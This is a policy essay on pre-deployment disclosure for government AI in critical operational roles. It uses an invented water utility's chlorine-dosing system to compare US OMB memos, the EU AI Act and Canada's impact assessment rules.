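# What governments should publish before putting AI into critical operational roles

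## What pre-deployment disclosure is and what it is meant to do

Governments are adding artificial intelligence to the software they have long used to run public services. US federal agencies reported more than 3,600 uses of AI in 2025 (Brookings, *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government*, 2026). Many of those uses speed up office work, but others affect services that people physically depend on. In September 2026, for example, the Federal Aviation Administration began limited use of SMART, a tool that recommends schedule and route changes to air traffic staff (Ryan, *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool*, 2026).

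Pre-deployment disclosure is the set of documents that an agency publishes before it switches on an AI system. An outsider should be able to learn from them what the system is for, how it failed in testing, what keeps the service safe when the system fails, who reviewed it, and what the agency has withheld. The same documents would still be useful if published a year later, but the public would already have been exposed to the risks they describe.

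### Critical operational roles and degrees of authority

An AI system has an operational role when it controls or directly shapes how a service runs. The role is critical when a failure of that service could injure people or cut off something essential. For example, software that drafts a utility's letters about unpaid bills is administrative, while software that predicts when the head office's air conditioning will need a repair is operational but not critical. Most critical roles involve operational technology, the hardware and software that monitor and control physical equipment such as pumps, switches and signals.

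Most rules on government AI were developed for decisions about individuals, such as who gets a benefit or a visa, and people who are wrongly refused can appeal. When AI is used in an operational service such as water treatment, people who drink badly treated water have no decision to appeal, so more of the protection has to come before deployment.

The example throughout is an invented water utility, with round figures to keep the arithmetic easy. It has a 5,000-cubic-metre tank of treated water, with 1,000 cubic metres flowing in each hour and the same amount flowing out to a city. An operator now sets the dose of chlorine added at the inlet, and the utility wants an AI system to set it from readings of flow, temperature and water quality. Too little chlorine can let disease through, and too much can make the water unpleasant and, at high enough levels, harmful.

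Volume divided by flow gives five hours, the average time that water spends in the tank. If we simplify by assuming that the water mixes perfectly and the chlorine does not decay, the share of a dosing error that has reached the outlet after *t* hours is 1 − e^(−t/5), or about 18 per cent after one hour and 63 per cent after five. Someone therefore has time to catch a mistake if they are watching and the chlorine sensor is accurate.

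The utility could give the AI three degrees of authority over the dose:

- **Advising.** The AI displays a suggested dose. The operator decides, and enters the setting by hand.
- **Acting with approval.** The AI prepares the change and sends it to the pump controller once the operator accepts it.
- **Acting alone.** The AI changes the dose by itself, while the operator watches and can step in.

Moving an AI from giving advice to taking actions that a person approves requires a data connection through which the AI can write to the controller. Although a person still makes the final decision on the AI's actions, a software fault or an intruder can also send commands through that connection.

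In December 2025, nine cyber security agencies from seven countries addressed these differences in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, published by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). They suggest that operators feed the recommendations of passive systems into their existing procedures for approving changes. They urge caution with active systems, because trouble can escalate before operators notice, and advise limiting active control without a human in the loop. They also think that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such settings.

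Requiring approval is not always safer, though. A safety mechanism may have to act at once to prevent harm, and waiting for a person to approve would then defeat its purpose, as the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) notes in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (memo M-25-21, April 2025), which contains the main US federal rules on agencies' use of AI. An automatic shut-off for a chlorine gas leak would be an example.

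A system's authority in practice can also differ from its authority on paper. An operator who has accepted several hundred good recommendations in a row may stop checking them. OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Memo M-24-10, the predecessor of the current rules, calls this automation bias and defines it as the tendency to favour automated suggestions unduly and to ignore or fail to seek contrary information. A disclosure that promises only that "a human makes the final decision" therefore provides almost no information. The utility should publish what the operator sees, how long the operator has to respond, and how often operators overruled the system in trials.

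### Recording, notifying, publishing, and publishing first

An agency can complete an impact assessment (a structured written review of how a system may affect people and services) or show the regulator its file without the public learning anything about the system. An official asked about openness may still cite either step.

OMB memo M-25-21 currently requires US federal agencies to complete an impact assessment before they deploy high-impact AI, which is roughly AI whose output is a basis for significant decisions about rights or safety. The assessment must include the results of an independent review and the signature of the person who accepts the risk. The memo does not require agencies to publish the assessment, so it can remain an internal record.

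Notifying an overseer shares information with only one more office. US agencies that exempt a system from a required safeguard must report this to OMB within 30 days. The EU AI Act, a 2024 law that binds both companies and public bodies, classifies AI safety components in water supply, energy supply and road traffic as high-risk. Their makers must keep technical documentation that authorities can inspect. Regulators can read material that would be unsafe to publish and can order changes, but citizens have to trust them to be diligent.

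Publication makes information available to everyone else, usually through a public register that lists AI systems with set fields for each. Most US agencies must post an inventory of their AI uses at least once a year. British central government bodies must publish a record for each algorithmic tool in scope, or show how they plan to, under the UK government's *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025). They fill in a form, the UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023).

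Neither register guarantees that anyone can read about a system before it runs. US agencies post their inventories once a year, so an agency that launches a system the day after posting can wait almost twelve months to list it. The UK government asks bodies to publish a record when they pilot or deploy a tool, and keeps records of tools at the pre-deployment stage internal. M-24-10 required agencies to give public notice in plain language, but OMB grouped this with the practices to follow while using a system rather than those to complete beforehand. The minimum practices in the 2025 memo no longer include it.

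In Canada, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires the responsible official to publish the final results of an algorithmic impact assessment before the system goes into production. The Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023) require both that assessment and the peer review findings, in full or in summary, to be published before launch. This duty applies even when an officer makes the final decision, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

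The Canadian directive has the best timing, but it covers administrative decisions about clients, and setting a chlorine dose is not one. The OMB memos apply to federal agencies, so they would not bind a city's water utility either. The invented utility can still use all of these rules as models.

"Before use" also needs a definition. An AI in shadow mode, which computes a dose from live data but does not send it to the pump, is not yet in use. A two-week pilot in which the AI sets the dose at night counts as use, regardless of its label in the project plan. OMB exempts pilots of limited scale and duration from its minimum practices, subject to conditions. It seems hard to justify using that exemption to delay publication for a system that affects drinking water.

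### The case for publishing early

The first argument for early publication is that outsiders find errors that insiders miss. The independent reviewer that OMB requires works inside the agency and will tend to share its assumptions. If the utility publishes its test conditions, an engineer at another plant might recognise the model of chlorine sensor and know that it drifts in cold water. The UK government lists the early discovery of problems among the benefits of its records. This benefit depends on how much detail is published, because outsiders can't find errors in general assurances.

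A second argument for disclosure is that an official who must sign a public statement that the fallback works has a strong reason to go and watch a test of it. The British guidance also claims that the records help senior officials understand the tools they are responsible for. It recommends completing a record even if no one will ever publish it, because doing so makes a team think through the risks. This weakens the argument for publication slightly, since some of the extra care comes from writing the document, which an agency could do without publishing it, but publication adds the prospect of an informed reader.

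The argument from timing seems the strongest of the three for operational systems. If the AI would let the chlorine level vary more widely than the operators did, even within legal limits, a kidney dialysis clinic would want to know, because it has to remove chlorine from its water before treating patients. Before launch, the utility can narrow the permitted range in an afternoon. A year later, it may have retrained its staff, retired the old controller and written the wider range into its vendor contract, which would make the change expensive.

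Officials also hope that openness will build public trust. It may reduce trust for a while if the published failures are serious, and that loss of trust would be justified.

### The case against

A utility's security officer would worry first that disclosure could help attackers. CISA and its partners list network diagrams, asset inventories, operating sequences, logic diagrams and safety-related information as data of lasting value to adversaries, and a careless disclosure could include most of these. An intruder could also use a description of how the AI fails and what the fallback is to work out which failure to provoke and what else to disable.

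The UK government is more relaxed about this risk. It argues that "obscurity is a weak cyber security defence" and that if publishing one of its records would endanger a tool, the tool very probably has weaknesses that need fixing anyway. But those records typically cover benefit scores and chatbots. Operational technology often includes old equipment that nobody can repair quickly, so secrecy may give operators valuable time to fix it. The risk also depends on how much detail governments publish. A diagram of the dosing controls would help an attacker, but a statement that operators had tested manual dosing, and how long it took, probably would not. Security concerns can therefore justify withholding particular facts, but they are a poor reason to publish nothing.

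People who worry about delay point out that human operators misjudge doses, so if the AI is better, every month of waiting allows avoidable errors. OMB wrote M-25-21 largely out of this concern. It tells agencies to cut "bureaucratic bottlenecks" and requires them to assess the effects of not using AI as well as those of using it. This is a fair objection to a long approval process, but a weaker one to publication, because most of the time goes to testing and review, which a careful utility would do anyway. Posting the finished documents adds days, or some weeks if the public can comment.

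The work that disclosure requires is easier to measure. British teams typically need three to five hours to write a record once they have the information. The Canadian questionnaire has 65 questions on risk and 41 on mitigation, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. Neither figure includes getting facts from a vendor or running tests, which for a dosing system would take much longer than the writing. The objection that disclosure takes too much work is stronger for a small utility with two engineers than for a ministry.

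The most uncomfortable objection to mandatory disclosure is that officials will merely learn to fill in forms, and that a complete-looking file can make a dangerous system appear safe. Evidence supports at least part of this. Brookings found that more than 85 per cent of the high-impact uses deployed in 2025 lacked some of the required information about how agencies manage the risks. A missing entry does not prove that the agency skipped the test, but the gaps show that a duty to report does not by itself produce complete records. Brookings could count the gaps only because the inventories were public. If the records were purely internal, the same gaps could exist without outsiders knowing. This is a reason to enforce the requirements and to ask for details that a reader can check independently, such as a date, a measured error rate or the name of a reviewer.

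### What the disclosure should hold

For the water utility, a full pre-deployment disclosure would contain these items, in the order in which an official would prepare them:

1. A statement of whether the system has a critical operational role and how much authority it has, with the reasons for any determination (a written finding that a use presumed to be high-impact is not) or waiver (a written decision to excuse the system from a safeguard).
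2. The impact assessment, including the purpose of the system and the case for using AI at all.
3. A description of the system and its data, with the vendor's facts and a model card, a short document on what the model is for, how its makers tested it and where it does badly.
4. The test results, arranged by failure mode: each specific way in which the system can go wrong, with its cause and its effect on the water.
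5. The fallback, meaning the procedure and equipment that keep the water safe when the AI is wrong, unavailable or off, and the evidence that operators can take over in time.
6. The findings of an independent review by people who did not build, buy or approve the system, and the utility's replies to them.
7. A list of what the utility withheld, on what grounds, and who has read the restricted annex, the part reserved for regulators, auditors or cleared reviewers.
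8. An entry in a public register that leads to all of the above.
9. The dated decision to switch the system on, signed by a named official, with proof that publication came first.

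## Deciding which systems must be disclosed

The utility's disclosure must first state whether the dosing system has a critical operational role. No existing rule uses that phrase, so officials work with legal categories written mostly for other systems. The same chlorine controller can fall inside some of these categories and outside others. To compare them, suppose each rule applied to the utility.

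### The US federal test

Memo M-25-21 covers only AI, which OMB defines to include all machine learning, however simple, but not software that follows only rules written by people. The memo would therefore cover a model that has learned from past readings how to set the chlorine dose at a water plant. Many plants already have a controller that uses a fixed formula to raise the dose in proportion to the flow. The memo does not cover that controller, although a fault in it could do the same damage.

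AI is high-impact under the memo when its output serves as "a principal basis" for something an agency decides or does, and the result is a significant, material, legal or binding effect on any of these:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programmes
- access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
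- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets or resources, including high-value property and sensitive or classified information

A chlorine dose affects health, and a city's water supply is critical infrastructure, so the system fairly clearly has effects on the memo's list. Any argument will be about whether the AI's output is the "principal basis" for the dose, a term the memo doesn't define. If the AI acts alone, its output is the only basis, and if an operator approves each change, the output is still what the operator is approving. The advisory version is harder to classify because it depends on how operators use the AI's figure. The figure is a cross-check if they work out a dose from the flow and a laboratory sample before glancing at it, but it is the principal basis if they simply copy it into the controller. A project plan can't establish which of these operators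 will do, but logs from a trial might.

Under OMB's definition, a system can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight" of the decision or action. OMB also accepts, in a footnote, that AI can be part of a high-impact process without being a principal basis for what the agency does. That exclusion is reasonable for a tool that tidies the wording of a safety report, but it is also the easiest way for an agency to avoid the work that a high-impact finding requires.

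OMB lists fifteen categories of use that it presumes to be high-impact, so agencies don't have to argue every case from the definition. The first category covers safety-critical functions of critical infrastructure, emergency services, fire and life safety systems, food safety mechanisms, and traffic control and other systems that control physical transit. Another covers the transport, safety and use of hazardous chemicals, so chlorine dosing probably falls under both. But like the definition, the presumption applies only to AI that serves as a principal basis for a decision or action, and officials can rebut it with a written determination.

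OMB's 2024 memo, M-24-10, was more specific. It had a separate category for AI that affects safety, and the category's list of presumed uses named dams, electrical grids, water and wastewater systems, and nuclear reactors. The current phrase "critical infrastructure" very likely covers all of these. But an engineer could find "water" in the old list, and now has to know that waterworks count as critical infrastructure and then decide which of their functions are safety-critical. Naming examples has no downside, and OMB could usefully restore them.

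### The EU test

The EU AI Act has a narrower category. Point 2 of Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, covers AI systems intended as safety components in the running of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and water, gas, heating or electricity supplies. Emergency dispatch is listed separately in the annex, and AI in civil aviation or rail can be high-risk under product-safety law instead.

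The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission reads point 2. According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's summary in *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), an AI system must meet three conditions: it is intended as a safety component, it serves one of the listed sectors, and the organisation using it is a designated "critical entity". Drinking water is plainly one of the sectors, but the other two conditions are more difficult.

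The Commission interprets a safety component as one that directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure against risks that would physically harm people or property. It may do so by detecting dangerous situations or urgent maintenance needs, by preventing, limiting or mitigating harm, or by supervising another system that has a safety function. The Commission excludes AI that only informs, supports, organises or optimises. The draft's two examples for water, an AI pressure sensor and a system that predicts sewer overflows affecting drinking water, both count as high-risk.

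Chlorine dosing fits this reading awkwardly because it protects the people who drink the water but does nothing for the integrity of the tank or the pipes. The classification also depends on the intended purpose the provider, usually the vendor, declares. Software described as keeping disinfectant within safe limits looks like a safety component, but another vendor could sell much the same software as a way to cut chemical costs, and it would then look like an optimiser.

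The Commission's other examples partly follow the degree of authority. An AI that adjusts traffic lights is high-risk, while a platform that analyses traffic without triggering any change is not. But an engineer would struggle to tell apart two of the examples for electricity grids. *Critical Infrastructure*, a page on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, places a tool that detects anomalies in grid data in scope when it supports decisions about load or shutdown, but out of scope when it detects them for an operator to check. The page also leaves out a system that forecasts grid imbalances, on the grounds that it has no direct link to harm, even though, according to the page, its errors could disturb the grid and the electricity supply.

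The European Commission agrees with OMB that human involvement does not change a system's classification, because it does not change the system's purpose. A provider may still use the operator's role as evidence that the AI performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, which can qualify a system for an exemption. McCann FitzGerald expects that exemption to matter little for infrastructure, since a system that directly protects a plant does more than clerical work. A vendor also cannot avoid the high-risk classification by selling the forecasting and dosing modules separately, because the Commission would assess components that jointly serve a high-risk purpose as one system.

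The critical-entity condition has the oddest results. National governments designate critical entities under a separate directive on resilience. Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines on that directive, a body qualifies if it provides an essential service, operates in the country, and would cause significant disruption if an incident stopped that service. The invented utility delivers 24,000 cubic metres of water a day, enough for about 160,000 people at 150 litres each, so it might well be designated. A small town could buy the same software, with the same faults, and not be designated.

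The draft adds that a critical entity need not tell its AI vendor that it has been designated; it can ask for a product that meets the high-risk requirements. There are sensible security reasons for this discretion, but citizens may be unable to check whether the law applies to their local waterworks. That makes designation a poor trigger for a duty to publish.

### The Digital Omnibus

Two months after the Commission released its draft, the European Parliament and Council of the European Union amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus. Under the amendment, a component has a safety function if it is meant to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety, or to property. A component meant to protect people who drink the water would therefore qualify, whether or not it also protects the pipes.

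The lawmakers also provided that AI used solely for non-safety aspects of optimisation, efficiency, automation or convenience is not a safety component. However, the next paragraph brings back any system whose failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* calls this the consequence-based route and notes that it captures systems that at first seem unrelated to safety. For example, a dosing controller sold purely to save money would qualify if a wrong dose could make people ill.

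That is hard to reconcile with the draft chapter on infrastructure, which includes a system only if it performs one of the listed protective functions. But the regulation is law, and the companion volume on general principles, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), acknowledges that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A vendor's lawyer could still argue for a narrower reading by citing the recitals to the Omnibus, which state that the old definition risked making too many systems high-risk. Under the Act's wording, the controller is probably covered, at least when it acts alone.

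The Omnibus also postponed the category's duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Lawmakers said technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to McCann FitzGerald, systems already in use on the new date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A utility that counts as a public authority and switches on its AI in January 2027 could run it for about three and a half years before the duties applied.

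### Canada and three American states

Canada's directive fits operational technology badly. It covers administrative decisions that officials make under legal powers and that affect someone's rights, privileges or interests. A federal department with its own water plant could therefore have to publish an assessment of an AI billing tool that recommended which households should lose their water supply for not paying. The pump controller would fall outside the directive because it doesn't decide anyone's case.

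State laws in the US have similar origins, and those of Connecticut, New York and California cover only state agencies, so they would not apply to a city's utility. Connecticut's Public Act 23-16, from 2023, is the broadest. It requires an annual public inventory of every AI system that state agencies use, whatever its purpose, so an AI pump controller at a state facility should appear. The law also requires an impact assessment before use, but the assessment is meant to prevent unlawful discrimination and disparate impact, so a dosing system that endangered everyone equally could pass it.

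New York's LOADinG Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2024 and legislators amended in early 2025, mainly covers tools for employment decisions and a state inventory of AI. The inventory could list an operational system, such as one that helps run a water supply, but residents would learn nothing about that system from the provisions on employment tools.

A 2023 California law, AB 302, requires the Department of Technology to inventory "high-risk automated decision systems" in state government. The definition covers systems that assist or replace human discretionary decisions with a "legal or similarly significant effect", such as those on access to housing, education, employment, credit, health care and criminal justice. The department surveyed nearly 200 state bodies, and none declared a high-risk system, the news outlet CalMatters reported in 2025. CalMatters pointed out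 that the prison system used scores predicting whether people would reoffend, and that the unemployment agency had used software to flag claims as fraudulent.

The wording of the definition explains part of this result. An agency can reason that a score is only one input, that staff still use their discretion, or that the effect is not "similarly significant". These readings are not very convincing for a reoffending score, since the definition includes systems that merely assist a decision. But the agencies classified their own systems, and the department relied on their reports. A count of zero is therefore weak evidence about how much risky automation California has.

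Even an honest survey could have produced the same zero if agencies were using AI in operational systems. California's Department of Water Resources, for example, runs dams and large pumping plants. If it let an AI control a pump, it could plausibly answer "none", because setting a pump speed is not a discretionary decision about anyone's legal position.

### A trigger based on consequence and authority

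A rule for operational technology could rest on two facts that a plant engineer can establish. The first is the worst plausible outcome if the AI's output were wrong and nobody noticed, which would determine whether the agency has to publish. The second is how much authority the AI has over the equipment, which would determine how much the agency has to publish.

Suppose the utility normally doses chlorine at 1 milligram per litre and wants at least 0.5 at the outlet of its tank. A faulty sensor leads the AI to cut the dose to zero. In the simplified tank model, the outlet concentration after *t* hours is e^(−t/5), which falls to 0.5 after about three and a half hours. Most operators would reject a dose of zero, but a dose of 0.4 seems more reasonable and might be approved. The outlet concentration would then be 0.4 + 0.6e^(−t/5), which takes about nine hours to fall to 0.5, longer than an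 eight-hour shift. Under-treated water would eventually reach the city in either case, so the utility would have to publish.

An AI that acts alone, or that sends its commands once an operator approves them, would need the full disclosure. An advisory system could start with a shorter one covering its purpose, the errors found in testing and how often operators overruled it. It would need the full version if operators accepted nearly all its advice or had no independent reading to check it against.

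The table compares the tests for the dosing system, again supposing that each rule applied to the utility.

| Test | AI advises | Operator approves each change | AI acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMB, M-25-21 | Depends on how far operators rely on it | Probably covered | Covered |
| European Commission, draft guidelines | Probably not covered | Unclear | Arguable, and only for a critical entity |
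| EU AI Act as amended | Arguable | Probably covered, subject to the Commission's critical-entity condition | Covered on its wording, subject to the same condition |
| Canadian directive | Probably not covered | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |
| Connecticut inventory | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| California inventory | Probably not covered | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |
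| Consequence and authority | Short disclosure | Full disclosure | Full disclosure |

The hardest design question is whether independent safeguards should count when deciding if a system must be disclosed. If a separate device refuses any dose below 0.6, the AI cannot by itself push the outlet below 0.5. The European Commission would take such a backup into account when classifying a system. There is a case for this, because it rewards good engineering and spares operators of low-risk systems some paperwork. But the device may depend on the same faulty sensor as the AI, and outsiders could not find this out if having the device had exempted the utility from publishing. It seems better to judge the consequence as if the safeguard were absent, and to let the utility show in its disclosure that the safeguard works.

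This trigger would cover more systems than the EU's. The grid forecast that the AI Act Service Desk leaves out would need at least a short disclosure, because its errors can affect the electricity supply. A tool that predicts maintenance needs on a gas pipeline might need one too. The head office's air conditioning would remain exempt. The extra work for small utilities is the main reason to keep the advisory version short.

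"Plausibly", like "principal basis", is open to abuse. An engineer who thinks only of sudden failures will also miss slow ones. A small, steady error in controlling the acidity of water can corrode lead pipes for months before anyone notices, so the rule would have to require agencies to consider long periods as well as the next shift. A test of physical consequence also doesn't cover a reoffending score or a wrongly refused benefit, so it would have to be used with the existing tests for decisions about people.

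California's count of zero suggests that an agency should also name the systems it considered and left out, and explain each exclusion in a sentence. For the invented utility, one entry might read: "Pump maintenance predictor: excluded because a missed warning cannot interrupt supply while the standby pump is available." A retired operator who knows that the standby pump has been broken since spring could then object.

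## Writing and publishing the impact assessment

Once the utility decides that its dosing system needs a full disclosure, it has to write the impact assessment. The most complete public template is Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment, an online questionnaire that federal departments complete before they automate decisions about people. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat maintains the questionnaire and offers it under an open licence, so a city utility could fill it in, though no Canadian rule requires this. The Government of Canada also suggests that departments consider complying voluntarily for AI that falls outside the rules.

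### How the Canadian score works

The 65 questions about risk add up to a raw impact score of at most 169 points. The other 41, about consultations and safeguards, add up to a mitigation score of at most 77. The Secretariat weights each question by how much risk it adds or removes. A department that earns at least 80 per cent of the mitigation points (62 of the 77) deducts 15 per cent from its raw impact score, and one that earns fewer deducts nothing. The resulting current score places the system at one of four impact levels.

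The level determines which safeguards the department must have. The table shows the main ones that the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat set in the 2023 version of the directive.

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of maximum score | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| Official description | Little to no impact | Moderate impact | High impact | Very high impact |
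| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head, the department's top official | Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |
| Human makes the final decision | Not required | Not required | Required | Required |
| Expert reviewers | None | At least one | At least one | At least two |
| Public notice | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and a description of the system | Notice and a description of the system |
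| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Documentation, recurring courses and a check that staff took them |
| Continuity and recovery plans | None | None | Required | Required |

Officials have since amended the directive, so anyone copying the table should check the current appendix. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a set of proposed amendments, removes the separate requirement for continuity plans. Federal departments may lose little, because the government's security rules also cover continuity. But a water utility that borrowed only this directive would lose the continuity requirement, which is the one it needs most.

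A department fills in the questionnaire at the start of design, when the answers can still change the project, and again before launch, to confirm that they describe what it built. It must publish the second version, in English and French, on the government's open data portal. After launch, the department must review the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

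### A score for the chlorine system

The Secretariat divides the risk questions into six areas. The last column of this table gives round-number guesses at what the dosing system might score.

| Area | Questions | Maximum | Chlorine system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 10 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 8 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 9 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 21 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 8 |
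| Total | 65 | 169 | 60 |

The system scores fairly high for its algorithm, because a model that has learned from past readings is hard to explain, and low for its data, because flow and temperature readings contain no personal information. Its 60 points are 36 per cent of the maximum, which puts it at Level II. If the utility also earned 62 mitigation points, the score would fall to 51, or 30 per cent, and the system would stay at Level II. At that level, software that sets the disinfectant dose for about 160,000 people would need one expert reviewer and a public notice. The 2023 table would not require senior approval, a human decision on each dose or a plan for when the software stops working.

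Different guesses might give a higher level, but the maximum scores limit how high a physical system can go. A system that scored full marks on all twenty impact questions, and nothing elsewhere, would have 52 points, or 31 per cent, and Canada would describe its impact as moderate. The data area carries more points than the impact area. A system that scored zero on data could reach at most 114 points, or 67 per cent, so it could not get to Level IV even if it could poison many people.

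The instructions make this worse by telling departments to select the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. This is cautious for questions about safeguards, because a department gets no credit for a measure it can't confirm, but for questions about risk, not knowing the answer lowers the risk score. Suppose the vendor won't explain how its model works or whether it keeps learning during use, so the utility loses 12 of its 17 points for system and algorithm. The raw score falls from 60 to 48, and the mitigation deduction brings it to 40.8, or 24 per cent, which is Level I. The utility would no longer need an expert to review its software, even though it would know less about that software than before. Anyone who adapts the form should reverse this rule for the risk questions, so that an unknown answer gets the highest score.

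### Questions that do not fit a water plant

The only question in the decision area is about the administrative decision that the system makes or supports, and the line of business that decision belongs to. The utility has no sensible answer, because setting a chlorine dose doesn't decide anyone's application. It would also answer "none" to most questions about dignity, privacy and personal information. The form's mitigation questions give credit for a process that lets clients challenge decisions, system-generated reasons, and methods of de-identifying data. Unless the form leaves out questions that don't apply, the utility could miss the 62 points for reasons unrelated to water safety.

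Other questions transfer well. The form lists impacts on health and on ecosystems, and the latter matter if the plant ever discharges chlorinated water into a river. It also covers how long an effect lasts and whether it is reversible. A question about how the system performs for people with different characteristics could prompt the utility to think about dialysis patients and infants, even though it sounds irrelevant to a pump. The questions about audit trails and data quality are useful almost anywhere.

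The larger problem is what the form leaves out. None of its areas, as the Secretariat describes them, deals with a broken sensor, a lost connection or the time between a fault and its effect on people. The utility should add questions of its own and answer them with numbers where it can:

- What is the largest dosing error the AI could cause, and how soon would the water leaving the tank fall outside its limits?
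- How many people would receive that water, and which of them would it harm first?
- Which instruments must be accurate for the AI to be accurate, and do the alarms rely on the same ones?
- How long would an operator take to notice a fault at three in the morning?

The tank model already gives rough times for the first question, but the utility can't answer the last one without taking measurements. If it writes that question down at the design stage, the engineers will at least know what they have to measure.

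### The American and European assessments

OMB takes a different approach in memo M-25-21. Agencies that want to use high-impact AI write a document with seven elements, and there is no score. For the dosing system, these would be:

1. The purpose of the AI and its expected benefit, such as fewer hours each month outside the target chlorine range.
2. The quality of the data and whether they suit the task. A model trained on three dry years may know little about floodwater.
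3. The potential impacts on the people who drink the water.
4. The schedule and procedure for reassessing the system.
5. The costs.
6. The results of an independent review.
7. The signature of the person who accepts the risk.

This suits a water plant better than the Canadian form does, because it doesn't assume there is a client or an application. The first and fifth elements also let readers compare the AI with a cheaper option, such as a fixed-formula controller. They could reasonably conclude that the utility doesn't need AI, which the Canadian score would never show.

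OMB's format has the opposite weakness because it has no fixed questions. One agency can write forty pages on potential impacts, another can write a paragraph, and both can say they have covered the element. Publishing the assessments would let outsiders compare them, but the memo doesn't require it, so a resident who finds the system in a federal inventory might have to file a records request to learn anything about its risks.

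The EU's version is the fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27 of the AI Act. Under the text adopted in 2024, public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, must complete one before they first use a high-risk system. They describe how they will use the system, for how long and how often, and who is likely to be affected. They also set out the specific risks of harm, how people will oversee the system, and what they will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. They send the results to the national market surveillance authority, the regulator that enforces the Act. Public authorities also enter a summary in a database, but Article 27 does not require them to publish the assessment itself.

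Article 27 also exempts AI systems in point 2 of Annex III, which covers critical infrastructure. A city would have to assess an AI that ranks emergency calls or decides who qualifies for help with water bills, but not one that controls chemical dosing in the water supply, even if the Act classifies it as high-risk.

Article 27 does not require an impact assessment for critical infrastructure. This exception is hard to defend by arguing that infrastructure doesn't affect fundamental rights, because the EU Charter protects life and physical integrity. Lawmakers may have thought that the vendor's safety duties were enough. Those duties matter, and a vendor can explain its model better than a city can. But a vendor in another country doesn't know that a plant's tank holds five hours of water, or that one person covers the night shift. Such facts belong in an assessment by the organisation that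 runs the plant.

### How many assessments Canada has published

Of these three regimes, only Canada's requires the full assessment to be published, so it is the only one with a publication record that outsiders can examine. *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians*, a 2024 article in The Conversation, counted only 18 published assessments about five years after the directive was introduced.

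In November 2025 the Canadian government released its first public list of federal AI systems. It covers more than 400 systems at 42 institutions, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025). Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, analysed all 409 entries and found that 39 per cent of the systems, about 160, were in production.

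Dividing 18 assessments by 409 registered systems gives 4 per cent, which is not a fair measure of how much of its AI Canada has assessed. The count of assessments is more than a year older than the register, 44 per cent of the listed systems are still in development, and many of the others do clerical or research work that the directive doesn't cover. The register also includes a system at the Canada Revenue Agency, which the Government of Canada says is exempt. Dividing 18 by 160 doesn't give a compliance rate either.

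Calculating a real rate would require the number of systems that need an assessment, and none of the register fields that Das and colleagues describe would supply it. In *Canada's proposed AI Register*, law professor Teresa Scassa recommended that entries link to the assessments, or at least indicate whether one exists. She noted that departments are meant to publish the assessments on the open data portal, and that some are available there.

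Still, 18 looks low, because the directive covers even tools that only summarise a file or score a client for an officer. The register includes a tool that picks out details for officers reviewing applications to hire foreign workers, and another that flags concerns in security screening. An auditor testing compliance could start by asking for the assessments of tools like these.

Nobody seems to have published a count of how many assessments came out late. The Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal* lists a release date for each assessment. For example, it gives 27 October 2021 for software that recognised proof of vaccination in the travel app ArriveCAN, 21 January 2022 for a tool that sorts visa applications, 18 April 2024 for an assistant that helps clear a backlog of pay cases, and 20 August 2025 for facial recognition in the passport programme. But the listings don't include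 launch dates, so readers can't tell from them whether each assessment was published before the system launched.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* has a section on timing under challenges and risks, so officials evidently thought it needed attention. The easiest remedy is for the utility to print on the first page of its assessment the date it published the document and the date it will first let the AI set a dose.

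### What the published assessments contain

The visa tool's assessment is the best studied. The tool sorts temporary visa applications by complexity and can find an applicant eligible, but it cannot refuse anyone. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examines the assessment alongside a published expert review and about 3,200 posts from Reddit forums on immigration.

Only nine of the 65 risk questions call for a long written answer. The department rated the tool at Level II overall but put its effect on rights and freedoms at "little to no impact", reasoning that the tool only sorts and approves and that it follows the law. The department also reported that the algorithm was not difficult to explain, yet gave little detail about which features the model uses or how it defines complexity. It listed bias tests, audit trails and logs of overrides, but repeatedly noted that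 many of these documents were not public. Readers needed the expert review to learn that the model was a decision tree, a fairly simple chain of yes-or-no rules.

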